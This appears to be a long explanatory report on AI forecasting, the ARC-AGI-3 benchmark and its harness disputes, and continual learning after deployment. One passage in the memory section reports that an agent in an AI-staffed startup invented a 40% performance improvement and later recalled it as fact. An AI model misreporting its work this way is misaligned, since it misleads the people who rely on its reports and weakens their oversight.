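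One of the largest is talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, gave it nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events and measured how badly it predicted the wording. The descriptions became harder to predict after 1930, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then the difficulty levelled off. Some of the increase may reflect new vocabulary rather than unexpected events. Asked to imagine 2026, talkie described a world of steamships and railways, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*

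Researchers can also use vintage models to test whether a system can reach ideas that came after its training text. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model with a 1911 cutoff could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The results so far are much more modest. Given a few examples of programs in Python, a language from the 1990s, talkie could write some very simple ones. In its most interesting success, it was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests that talkie understands inverse functions. Overall, though, a model of the same design trained on the modern web was far better at programming.

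The writer Robin Sloan asked talkie whether electric circuits might correspond to George Boole's logic, a connection that later became a foundation of digital computing. The answer was, "I think not." Sloan calls the test unfair because developers haven't trained talkie to reason at length, as they do current models. The model is also small, and many of its texts contain scanning errors, so its failures are weak evidence of what stronger models could discover. Its successes need checking too, because the training data accidentally includes some later text, and talkie can give a few details of the Second World War and the division of Germany.

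### Stable and changing systems

Past data is a better guide to some systems than to others. Storms follow the same physics this year as they did thirty years ago, even if warmer seas produce storms outside the usual range. A model can therefore apply what it learned from old storms to new ones, and Google DeepMind's hurricane model forecasts well under these conditions. Even so, chaos in the atmosphere makes weather forecasts essentially random after about 15 days.

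In markets and politics the rules can change, and people react to forecasts. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test of an AI system on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024, with controls for leakage. The AI did only as well as the market, and its written reasons showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters were certain of a rate cut, while the market put the chance in the low 90s and the AI's estimate fell below 90% at one point. The superforecasters were right, but a single decision can't show who has better judgement.

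*TemporalBench* (Weng, Cao and colleagues, February 2026) directly tested whether models can adjust a forecast when conditions change. Its 2,775 tasks use series of numbers from four fields. One group of tasks covers the history of a series, and a second requires a forecast. A third supplies background in words, and a fourth describes an upcoming event, such as extreme weather, that should alter the forecast. The table shows how often GPT-4o chose the right description of the future, such as a rising trend or greater volatility.

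| Data | Numbers only | With background and an upcoming event |
|---|---|---|
| Retail sales | 52.3% | 13.6% |
| Energy | 20.7% | 36.0% |
| Laboratory physical systems | 27.3% | 26.0% |
| Hospital patients | 21.3% | 29.8% |

With information about the event, accuracy was higher in two fields but collapsed in retail. Smaller numerical errors didn't reliably accompany better judgements about what would change. Weng and colleagues report that models were generally more accurate and steadier on energy and physical systems than on retail and hospital data, which they attribute to clearer patterns and less noise in the energy and physical data. GPT-4o's results only partly fit that description, because when given an event it did better on hospital patients than on physical systems.

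TemporalBench is weak evidence about current AI. The models it tested were already old when it appeared, and the main results include no human scores. The researchers also invented the retail and energy events and simulated their effects, so a model with sensible expectations about a real promotion or storm might be marked wrong.

A conditional forecast predicts what would happen if something changed, such as how a new law would affect crime. This comes closer to what the critics have in mind. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from autumn 2026, reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems on conditional questions, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. These experts are now using the strategy game Freeciv to measure causal forecasts,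 because they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

### Turning points

One reply to the critics is that people also forecast badly when a trend breaks. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting political and economic forecasts from experts. According to Harford, Tetlock's 2005 book reported that these forecasts were no more accurate than random guesses. Superforecasters do much better, but they have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would improve.

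In summer 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, that year. OpenAI published a solution to one in September. This alone is weak evidence that the forecasts were wrong, since events given a 5% chance should happen one time in 20. But Astral Codex Ten reports that both groups have underestimated AI progress every year, and suggests that the usual method of starting from a base rate may fail when forecasting AI progress.

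Good forecasters must also recognise when a trend will continue. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, futures traders shifted sharply towards betting that the Federal Reserve would stop raising interest rates. Superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, and the Fed kept raising rates. Good Judgment argues that an AI anchored to market prices would have followed the traders. That is a fair criticism of a system that copies prices, but the comparison included no AI, and an AI could forecast without using market prices.

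For questions that settle within a few months, the 2026 results contradict premise 2, the claim that AI systems do these things worse than people. The best systems with web search forecast about as well as elite human forecasters and clearly better than the public. It is still unclear how they compare at turning points, because ForecastBench and Metaculus group their results by type of question, not by whether a trend continued or broke. A person and an AI with the same average score could still differ greatly in the rare cases when a trend breaks.

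## Learning the rules of an unfamiliar environment

Forecasters can usually start from earlier cases, but a hotel guest facing an unfamiliar shower has to turn a tap and see what happens. The best-known test of whether AI systems can learn by trial and error in this way is ARC-AGI-3, a set of computer games without instructions that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The best AI score was below 1% at release and had reached 100% by November, although the result depends heavily on the harness, the software around the model.

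### From puzzles to games

François Chollet, an AI researcher who later co-founded ARC Prize, published ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the test, in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds per task. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but harder rules, and people take about five minutes per task.

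In a December 2024 post quoted by Willison (2024), Chollet wrote that language models' scores on ARC-AGI-1 had taken four years to rise from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o. OpenAI's o3 had just scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with far more computing power. By November 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-6.2 had reached 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

By then the foundation had reasons to distrust high scores on the grid puzzles. The puzzles encode colours as digits, and the foundation's prompt did not explain the code or name the test, but Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think still used the right colours in its reasoning, such as green for 3. The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), calls this strong evidence that the model's training data included a lot of ARC material. A company could also have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers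 and train on the results.

A small model can score well on ARC-AGI-1 after training only on ARC data. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters, trained from scratch, that solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks. Training and testing took just over four hours on one chip.

### How a game works

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn, the player can press one of up to five keys, undo the last move or click a cell, depending on the game. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. The designers left out words, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go", but players can rely on basic ideas about objects, symmetry and gravity.

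In the game cd82, for example, a target picture appears in the top left corner. One key rotates a container and another dips it in paint. The player must discover what each key does, realise that the container's orientation determines where the paint goes, guess that the aim is to copy the picture, and plan the moves.

The first level of each game is easy enough to serve as a tutorial. Pressing keys at random wins the first level of one game, ls20, about once in 355 attempts. Random play almost never wins the later levels, which add new rules and combine them with earlier ones.

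Anyone can play 25 of the games online. The other 110 are harder and mostly use different rules. The foundation tests commercial models on 55 of these. It calls them semi-private because testing a model through its developer's service carries a small risk of leaking them. It reserves the remaining 55 for a competition.

Ten members of the public tried each game without training, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. Many games had six or more finishers, and the median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that some people solved each one, not that a typical person can solve them all.

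### How the scoring works

The score for a level depends on the number of moves:

*level score = (human baseline ÷ AI's actions)²*

If the human baseline is 10 actions and the AI takes 20, it scores (10/20)² = 25%. If it takes 30, it scores about 11%, and if it takes 100, it scores 1%. The foundation squares the ratio because an AI that needed twice as many actions as a person would otherwise score 50%. Only actions in the game count, so a model can reason at any length before each one. The model is told in its prompt that the goal is to win, but not that extra actions lower its score.

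The baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed the level, rounded towards the slower player when the number of people is even. Until April 2026 it was the second-best player's result. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, changing the baseline and the cap on level scores together raised scores by about half a percentage point.

An AI that uses fewer actions than the baseline can score more than 100% on a level. The *ARC-AGI-3* report gives the maximum as 115% in its text, but its formula squares 1.15, which gives 132%. *VISTA* (2026), a later study of the same games, also gives 115%. The difference has little effect on high totals, because no game can score more than 100%.

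Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level has a weight of 1/15 and the last has 5/15. The foundation also stops an AI once it has used five times the median human number of actions on a level. The table shows an invented game in which every level has a human baseline of 10 actions.

| Level | AI's actions | Level score | Weight | Contribution to game score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
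| 1 | 10 | 100% | 1/15 | 6.7% |
| 2 | 20 | 25% | 2/15 | 3.3% |
| 3 | 30 | 11.1% | 3/15 | 2.2% |
| 4 | 10 | 100% | 4/15 | 26.7% |
| 5 | Stopped at 50 | 0% | 5/15 | 0% |
| Total | | | | 38.9% |

Real games usually have more levels. *Schema* (2026), another study of the public games, counts 183 levels in the 25 games, or about seven each.

The action limit could severely penalise an AI that learned slowly at first and then played well, because players must complete the levels in order. An AI stopped on level 2 of a five-level game also loses the marks for levels 3 to 5, which make up 80% of the total. The foundation considers the limit's effect negligible because an AI that took more than five times the human number of actions would earn less than 4% for the level anyway, but that reason doesn't account for the marks lost on later levels.

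A score of 100% is much better than an average person would get, because the baseline leaves out people who failed a level. OpenAI estimates from the foundation's logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI would benefit from a low human figure, but the scoring method makes a figure well below 100% likely.

### The scores in 2026

The table shows scores on the semi-private games under two harnesses. The standard harness keeps only a model's own notes, while the provider adapter preserves reasoning and condenses history.

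| Scores as of (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 4 December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 4 December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| 4 December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (harness not named) |

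The December figures for the standard harness come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a report on the foundation's annual results. ARC Prize lists 97.7% for Fable 5.2 without naming the harness. That score probably came from an adapter, because it is far above the model's score with the standard harness.

Opus 5 was the first model to make substantial progress on the standard harness. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that it finished five public games that no model had beaten before. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, the model translated tasks into algebraic notation and worked out equations for reflections on its own.

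Many other current models still do badly on ARC-AGI-3. An October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.8%, despite scoring 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2, and xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 10.1%. Models that can infer a rule from examples evidently can't always find one through trial and error. The foundation is preparing ARC-AGI-4, which will test invention.

### Memory or outside help

OpenAI raised the harness problem in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the foundation's harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move. Sol could still see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters. One frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record could hold only about 40 frames.

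OpenAI retested Sol on the 25 public games, this time keeping its reasoning from one move to the next and summarising old history instead of dropping it. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about one sixth as many tokens. Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the harder semi-private games, so that score can't be validly compared with Sol's 38.3%, although some coverage did so, including The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

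The September tests of Astra suggest why memory matters. On the standard harness, its score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapter, it scored between 98.4% and 99.9% over the same range. A model has less to reconstruct with the adapter than on the standard harness, where it has to reconstruct the game from its notes before every move and extra reasoning probably helps it do so.

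Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when the testers set its reasoning effort to "none", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. If that setting removes hidden reasoning altogether, the adapter had almost none to preserve, so most of the benefit must have come from how it handled the game's history. The foundation hasn't published a test that measures these two functions separately.

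One argument for counting the adapter score is that people also remember their thoughts. Someone at the foundation's testing centre who pressed a key to test an idea still remembered the idea when the screen changed. OpenAI also trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, and they have that access in ChatGPT and the company's coding tool, Codex. The adapter contains no hints about the games, and any developer who uses OpenAI's service can turn on the same features.

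The argument against the adapter is that the foundation wants to measure what a model can do without engineering around it. The *ARC-AGI-3* report argues that a future AGI would not need "task-specific external handholding". Deciding what to remember is part of learning a game, and an automatic summary may do some of that for the model. Outsiders also can't read the reasoning that the adapter preserves. If each company supplies its own adapter, differences in scores may reflect the adapters as well as the models.

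Chollet's position lies between these views. The Decoder reports that he rules out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings available to every customer, provided testers report the settings and the cost. He also concedes that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue".

The adapter score is fairer for comparing models with people, because the human testers never had to start again from written notes. The standard score is useful for measuring how well a model keeps notes to continue from when nothing else is carried over. Fable 5.2 does this best, leading GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points, although Astra is slightly ahead when its reasoning is preserved.

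Harnesses with strategies for particular games raise a more serious objection. Before the launch, the foundation asked researchers to build general harnesses using three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87, but the model scored 0% on BP35 with or without it. The Decoder described TR87 as a known environment, and the foundation concludes that success on games the builders had seen doesn't carry over to unseen ones.

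The example does not fully support that conclusion. The *ARC-AGI-3* report names ls20, ft09 and vc33 as the three games the builders targeted, and TR87 is not among them. The harness may therefore have worked on one unfamiliar game and failed on another. It used a general method, letting the model write code to search its own record of moves. In December the harness's lead developer, Alexis Fox, and colleagues won the foundation's prize for best paper with a similar approach.

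### Mistaking new games for old ones

In the spring of 2026, ARC Prize studied how models failed. Its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 runs by the two models, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The models often mistook an unfamiliar game for a famous one, including Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Breakout. GPT-5.5 thought ls20, a game about key combinations, might be Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. It wrote that "the central object might be the ball", as quoted in The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*.

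In Gentner's terms, the models matched surface features instead of relations. People often make this mistake when they search memory for an analogy, but it hurts performance here because each test of a false theory uses up moves.

The most common failure was noticing what an action did without working out why it mattered. In cd82, Opus 4.7 discovered by its fourth move that one key rotated the container, and by its sixth that another applied paint, but it never combined the two facts into a plan and scored 0%.

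Models also completed levels while misunderstanding the rules. In the game ka59, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions while acting on the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required it to match shapes and push objects. Opus 4.7 instead adapted its mistaken theory, concluding that it should click each target to fill it, and never recovered. This is very close to what the critics describe, because the model applied a past lesson in conditions where it no longer worked.

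When the models failed, Opus 4.7 tended to settle quickly on a wrong theory and stick with it, while GPT-5.5 tended to consider more possibilities, sometimes including the right one, but rarely committed to any. In one game, GPT-5.5 identified a mirror effect but then went back to guessing that it was playing Tetris or Pong.

The analysis has several weaknesses. AI coding tools did the first reading of the logs, although people checked the findings. GPT-5.5's explanations came from a special mode that prompted it to describe its thinking, so they may not match what happened in its scored runs. The foundation didn't report how often each failure occurred or whether human players made the same mistakes.

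The harness may also have caused some of the failures. A model that loses its reasoning after every move will struggle to use what it learned on the first level when it reaches the second. But forgetting can't easily explain why a model would mistake ls20 for Breakout.

ARC Prize reports that, four months later, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. That figure presumably comes from runs with the adapter, because such efficient play is hard to reconcile with a score of 62.7%. Astra wrote the rules of each game as logical statements and invented a shorthand for tracking its position and planning moves. Marcus had argued that language models lack explicit, updatable records of this kind.

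Premise 2, that AI systems do worse than people, is false for the best systems in games like these when they keep their reasoning between moves, but it remains true of many other models. The test also provides little evidence about time pressure, since the games don't advance until the player moves, and none about whether an AI keeps what it learned after a game ends.

People are still much more cost-efficient. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game. The foundation paid its human testers $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, or at most about $20 per game. The foundation defines AGI partly by how efficiently a system acquires skills, but it measures efficiency in moves rather than money or computation, which favours Astra.

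### General ability or practice on similar games

Astra could not have memorised the semi-private games unless they leaked, but it might have practised on thousands of similar ones. The foundation tries to exclude systems prepared specially for ARC-AGI-3, but it can't inspect a company's training data.

Systems built for the test have improved. A team called Tufa Labs won a preview contest in August 2025 with 12.58%, using a small network that learned to predict which actions would change the screen. The same team won the ARC-AGI-3 competition in December 2026 with 72.56%, using a system that can run offline, according to Faisal. The two contests used different games, so the scores are only roughly comparable, but the second score shows that a specialised system can do very well.

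Independent tests of Astra also suggest that its gains were uneven. On the standard harness, Astra scored eight times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3. But The Next Web reports that Astra scored 61 on a broad index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the same as the model it replaced. It was better at long pieces of knowledge work and worse at some other tasks, including customer support for a bank. One might expect a model that had become far better at learning anything new to show larger gains elsewhere, but a real improvement might not show up in a broad index because few tests require a model to discover unstated rules.

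The ARC Prize team thinks the year's mathematical discoveries, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, drew on the same mixture of exploration, planning, memory and choosing goals. This is plausible, since mathematicians also have to try approaches without knowing which will work. But the proofs came from several systems, and nobody has shown that the skill that solves the games also produced them.

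Part of the difficulty may have been reading the screen. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote five of the public games as short strings of text, keeping the logic as close to the originals as possible. Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five without being given the rules, while its preview version had scored 0.4% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games. The paper cautions that some of the original puzzles are inherently spatial, so the text versions may be easier. The public games are also easier than the semi-private ones. Still, the result suggests that some low scores reflected trouble with large grids more than an inability to infer rules.

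*Witness* (2026) offers the most direct evidence on the effects of practice. Its grid puzzles, which models see as text, also have hidden rules. *Witness* tested 18 models in the same harness and gave some of them the rules, to find out whether they struggled to discover the rules or to use them. Claude Opus 5 had major difficulty discovering the rules. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, still had trouble when it was given them.

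The researchers then trained a model on such puzzles with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward depended only on the outcome. A more elaborate method, which credited moves according to the theories still possible after them, worked no better.

Training improved performance on unseen puzzles, both those that combined familiar rules in new ways and those that used basic rules absent from the training puzzles. It also improved scores on four outside benchmarks. But when Abbood and colleagues trained models on questions about time, the gains hardly carried over to other tests of the same skill. Practice at discovering rules may therefore teach something more general than practice at answering a particular kind of question.

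If Astra practised on similar games, this result makes it less likely that it learned only tricks for those games. The result doesn't show how Astra was trained or how far its skill extends beyond small worlds on a grid. The human testers had no training on ARC-AGI-3, but they also had relevant experience. Most had presumably spent years using screens and keys, and many must have played other video games.

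## Keeping what is learned after deployment

A model that masters an ARC-AGI-3 game on Monday keeps what it learned only for that session. It worked out the rules through in-context learning, using the screens and moves in its context, and its weights did not change. If the harness opens a new session on Tuesday with an empty context, the model has to work out the rules again, whereas a person would probably remember most of them.

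Continual learning means adding new skills without losing old ones. A developer can add the new knowledge by changing the model's weights, or a harness can save information and return it to the context later. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, sorts tests of continual learning partly by where the new knowledge is stored.

### Why the weights stay fixed

Developers freeze a model's weights before release partly for safety. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, points out that if every user's feedback changed the model, malicious users could easily teach it to be racist. Well-meaning users would probably damage it too, through catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier abilities when it trains on new material. Researchers first described the problem in 1989, according to *Continual Learning Exam* (2026).

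A program with a single weight, *w*, shows how this happens. It predicts that a litre of water takes *w* minutes to boil, and its error is the square of the difference between *w* and the true time. The kettle at home takes 2 minutes and the one at the office takes 6. Training on the home kettle has set *w* to 2. The developer now trains the program on the office kettle alone, and each step moves *w* half the remaining distance to 6.

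| Training steps at the office | *w* | Error at home | Error at the office |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 16 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 9 | 1 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 12.25 | 0.25 |
| Many | 6 | 16 | 0 |

The training procedure measures only the error at the office, so the growing error at home does nothing to stop it.

One weight can't fit both kettles, but a network can forget a task even when it has enough weights for both. Suppose the program has a second weight, *v*, which it adds to the prediction only at the office. Both predictions would be correct with *w* at 2 and *v* at 4. But if training on the office kettle starts with *w* at 2 and *v* at 0, it raises both equally, because both affect the office prediction in the same way. Training stops when *w* is 4 and *v* is 2, which makes the office prediction correct but the home prediction 2 minutes too long.

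The developer could avoid this by mixing examples from home into the new training, or by freezing *w* and training only *v*. Similar methods exist for large models, but these have billions of weights, many of which contribute to more than one ability. Transformer reports some evidence that larger language models forget more.

People forget too, but usually gradually, and learning to park doesn't erase the ability to steer. Transformer attributes this to a division of labour in the brain. The hippocampus stores new memories quickly, in groups of neurons that overlap relatively little, so a new memory doesn't automatically overwrite an old one. The neocortex adjusts its connections slowly, more like an artificial network. In the kettle example, a hippocampus could record "office, 6 minutes" at once without changing *w*.

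An AI system with saved notes has a rough equivalent of both. The notes change quickly, and the weights change slowly, when the developer retrains the model. But what one user's agent writes in its notes doesn't normally reach the weights.

### Substitutes for lasting memory

The simplest substitute is to keep the whole record in a longer context. Transformer reports that several models can hold 1 to 2 million tokens, and that 2 million is about 25 novels. This preserves every word until the context is full, when the harness must drop or shorten something. A new session starts empty unless the harness reloads the record. Longer records also require more computation, because the model must process the whole record at every request, although providers can reuse some of that computation.

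An AI agent managing a café in Stockholm may have made mistakes because its record of past orders outgrew its context. The agent, Mona, is powered by Gemini and has managed the café since April 2026 for Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in business. Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. In Futurism's *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suggests that Mona forgot earlier orders once they had left its context. Nobody tested whether a longer context would have prevented the mistakes.

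Written notes can last across sessions. The model or the harness saves selected facts, and the harness later searches for the relevant ones and adds them to the context, a technique called retrieval. People can read and correct the notes. Anything that isn't written down is lost, and any note that the search misses is effectively lost too. Storage is cheap, but writing and searching the notes take extra computation.

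Notes can also preserve mistakes. The journalist Evan Ratliff set up a company staffed almost entirely by AI agents. One agent reported in detail that mobile performance had improved by 40%, although no development work had taken place. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents*, reports that once an agent had made something up, it kept the claim in its memory and later recalled it as true.

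Condensing the history is a compromise between keeping everything and keeping a few notes. The harness replaces a long record with a summary, which takes some computation to write but reduces the computation needed for later requests. The summary keeps the main points but loses details that may matter later. On ARC-AGI-3, a harness that condensed old history and also preserved the model's reasoning greatly raised scores.

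Retraining stores new knowledge in a model's weights, so it lasts and reaches every user. To limit forgetting, developers mix new material with old, as in the kettle example. Retraining a large model is slow and expensive, and the model learns nothing between rounds. A cheaper method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, much like freezing *w* and training *v*. According to Transformer, each added set uses about as much memory as a short phone video. The article says LoRA works for small changes but not large ones, just as sticky notes can amend a cookbook but can't turn it into a motorcycle repair manual.

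The most ambitious approach is to update weights while the model is in use. Google's Titans design attaches a small memory module to a frozen core model, and the module changes its own weights whenever it receives surprising input. The module can store a compressed record of a long history without a huge context, but it loses exact details. The updates also take computation, and each copy of the model may gradually diverge in behavior from the one its developer tested.

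A model can also edit its own weights directly. In November 2026, researchers at the University of Illinois and five other universities gave a 27-billion-weight model access to its own weights and to practice math problems (The Rio Times, *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights*, 2026). Its best edit raised its accuracy on unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. It withdrew its edit in five of the eight sessions under the main procedure. Every session started from the original weights, so the gains didn't accumulate.

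Earlier that month, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had GPT-6 Astra edit 0.016% of a small model's weights, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Such a large gain from a small edit may mean that the small model already had much of the ability but rarely used it.

### Different kinds of change

The best way to update a model depends on what has changed. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compared eight methods on one small model, Qwen3-8B, in July 2026. Some methods rewrote only the model's prompt, and others changed its weights.

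The model learned three unrelated subjects in turn: using software tools, answering questions about finance, and biology. GEPA, a method that repeatedly revises the prompt, raised accuracy on finance by almost 40%, but lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. SDFT was the only method to finish at or above the model's original score in all three subjects. It trains the model on new material while pulling it towards its own previous answers.

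The researchers then used monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026 to teach the model facts that had changed, and also tested it on facts that had stayed the same. GEPA learned the most new facts, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell further, from about 0.30 to 0.15, and it learned the new facts poorly. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, was the only weight-changing method that learned new facts without scoring lower on unchanged ones.

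The last comparison is the closest to what the critics describe. The model read companies' annual reports, one year at a time from 2015 to 2020, and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall in the next 30 days. Some patterns in the reports last for years, while others stop being predictive when conditions change, as they did with the COVID-19 pandemic. With SDFT, the model's accuracy on years it had not yet reached rose to about 62%, while with the prompt-writing methods and GRPO it fell.

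The 62% figure should be treated with caution because the range ended in 2020. By the last steps there was almost no later period left to test, and the figure may reflect one unusual year in the market. The model was also small, and its reasoning mode was off. Still, SDFT did best on new subjects and most damaged the model's knowledge of unchanged facts, so a claim that AI systems can or can't adapt to change has to specify the kind of change.

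### Tests of learning across tasks

A good score on a series of tasks doesn't show that a system learned from them, because a strong model might do well on every task without any memory. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, dealt with this by running each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once with a fresh start before every problem. They measured

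*gain = (score with experience − score from a fresh start) ÷ (maximum score − score from a fresh start)*

If an agent scores 0.40 from a fresh start and 0.55 with experience, and the maximum is 1, its gain is 0.15 ÷ 0.60, or 25% of the possible improvement.

The test covers six fields, including software, disease forecasting and poker. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with cryptic labels, where some prices are in cents and others in dollars. It scores higher if it needs fewer searches, so remembering these quirks helps. Halfway through, the database changes and some of what the agent learned becomes wrong.

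| How the system kept its experience | Model | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code, which condenses long histories | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Notes written by the model | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| Automatic extraction and retrieval (Mem0) | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Whole history in the context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
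| A growing playbook of advice (ACE) | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notes written by the model | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the whole history works better than using dedicated memory systems. It did beat most of the systems they tested, but with GPT-5.4 the retrieval system Mem0 did equally well at the same cost. The margins of error are also several points wide.

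Of all the systems, Sonnet using notes was the best at carrying knowledge over when conditions changed, but Sonnet adapted faster within new conditions when it had the whole history. The systems often formed a wrong belief early and kept it even after feedback that their answers were wrong. Opus 4.7 had made the same kind of mistake in the ARC-AGI-3 games.

*Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, tests longer professional work. Each of its 120 tasks has five linked assignments, and the agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. In one task, an engineer's agent compares two versions of a processor design and must later reuse the comparison to repair bugs and write a notice for customers. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 42.2% of all assignments with one attempt at each, and 47.7%, at a cost of about $720, when it could revise a failed attempt after feedback.

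These figures are weaker evidence about learning than the test's name suggests. Assignments have about 27 requirements on average, and an agent fails if it misses any of them. An agent that met each requirement 97% of the time, independently of the others, would therefore pass only about 44% of assignments. The AI grader also disagreed with human graders on about 3% of requirements. Agents could carry notes from task to task, but the researchers didn't run the same agents with their notes erased, which they acknowledge would be necessary to measure how much retained knowledge contributed.

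The test does show how much the harness matters. With a second attempt, the same six models passed an average of 28.2% of assignments in Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in OpenClaw, the two harnesses tested. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) lists several other tests of this kind, including FutureSim, in which agents forecast events as news arrives in chronological order.

Premise 2, that AI systems do these things worse than people, has strong support for lasting learning, even though neither set of main results includes human scores. Someone who works with an unfamiliar database for a week remembers much of what they learned without a purpose-built memory system. A model with frozen weights retains none of it unless the harness stores it, so the size of the gap in practice depends on how well the harness compensates.

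### The dispute over how much is missing

In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" for language models and predicted that nobody would solve it within the next few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed some months later. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 there was some evidence that the problem "is not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Transformer reports all four positions.

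With less than a month of 2026 left, the published evidence doesn't support Douglas's prediction. The best system in Asawa and colleagues' test achieved only a quarter of the possible gain, and the Illinois model had to start over in every session. However, "satisfying" is open to interpretation, and companies may have better unpublished methods. Neither of the two large tests included GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

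In June 2026, Patel set out the case against his own view in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. Supporters of that case concede that models learn very inefficiently during training, at perhaps a millionth of human efficiency by Patel's estimate. But they argue that a company pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. Users need the model to learn well within a session, and it keeps getting better at that. Employers often say that new staff take six months to become useful. If six months of experience could fit in the context, the weights might never need to change.

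A transcript of six months of full-time work would be about six times too long for the largest context that Transformer mentions. Six months is about 1,000 hours, which at 150 words a minute, roughly the speed of speech, comes to 9 million words, or about 12 million tokens. This leaves out everything the employee sees. A much shorter summary could work, but only if it kept the right things.

Patel doubts that size is the only obstacle. He cites Amodei's remark that a model may do worse on long contexts if its developer trained it on shorter ones, and thinks it hints that skill at short tasks doesn't automatically extend to long ones. He also argues that a store of experience can't keep growing with every user, and that compressing what they learn helps people generalise. He estimates that 30% to 50% of an AI company's computing power goes to serving users, and the models learn almost nothing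 from that work.

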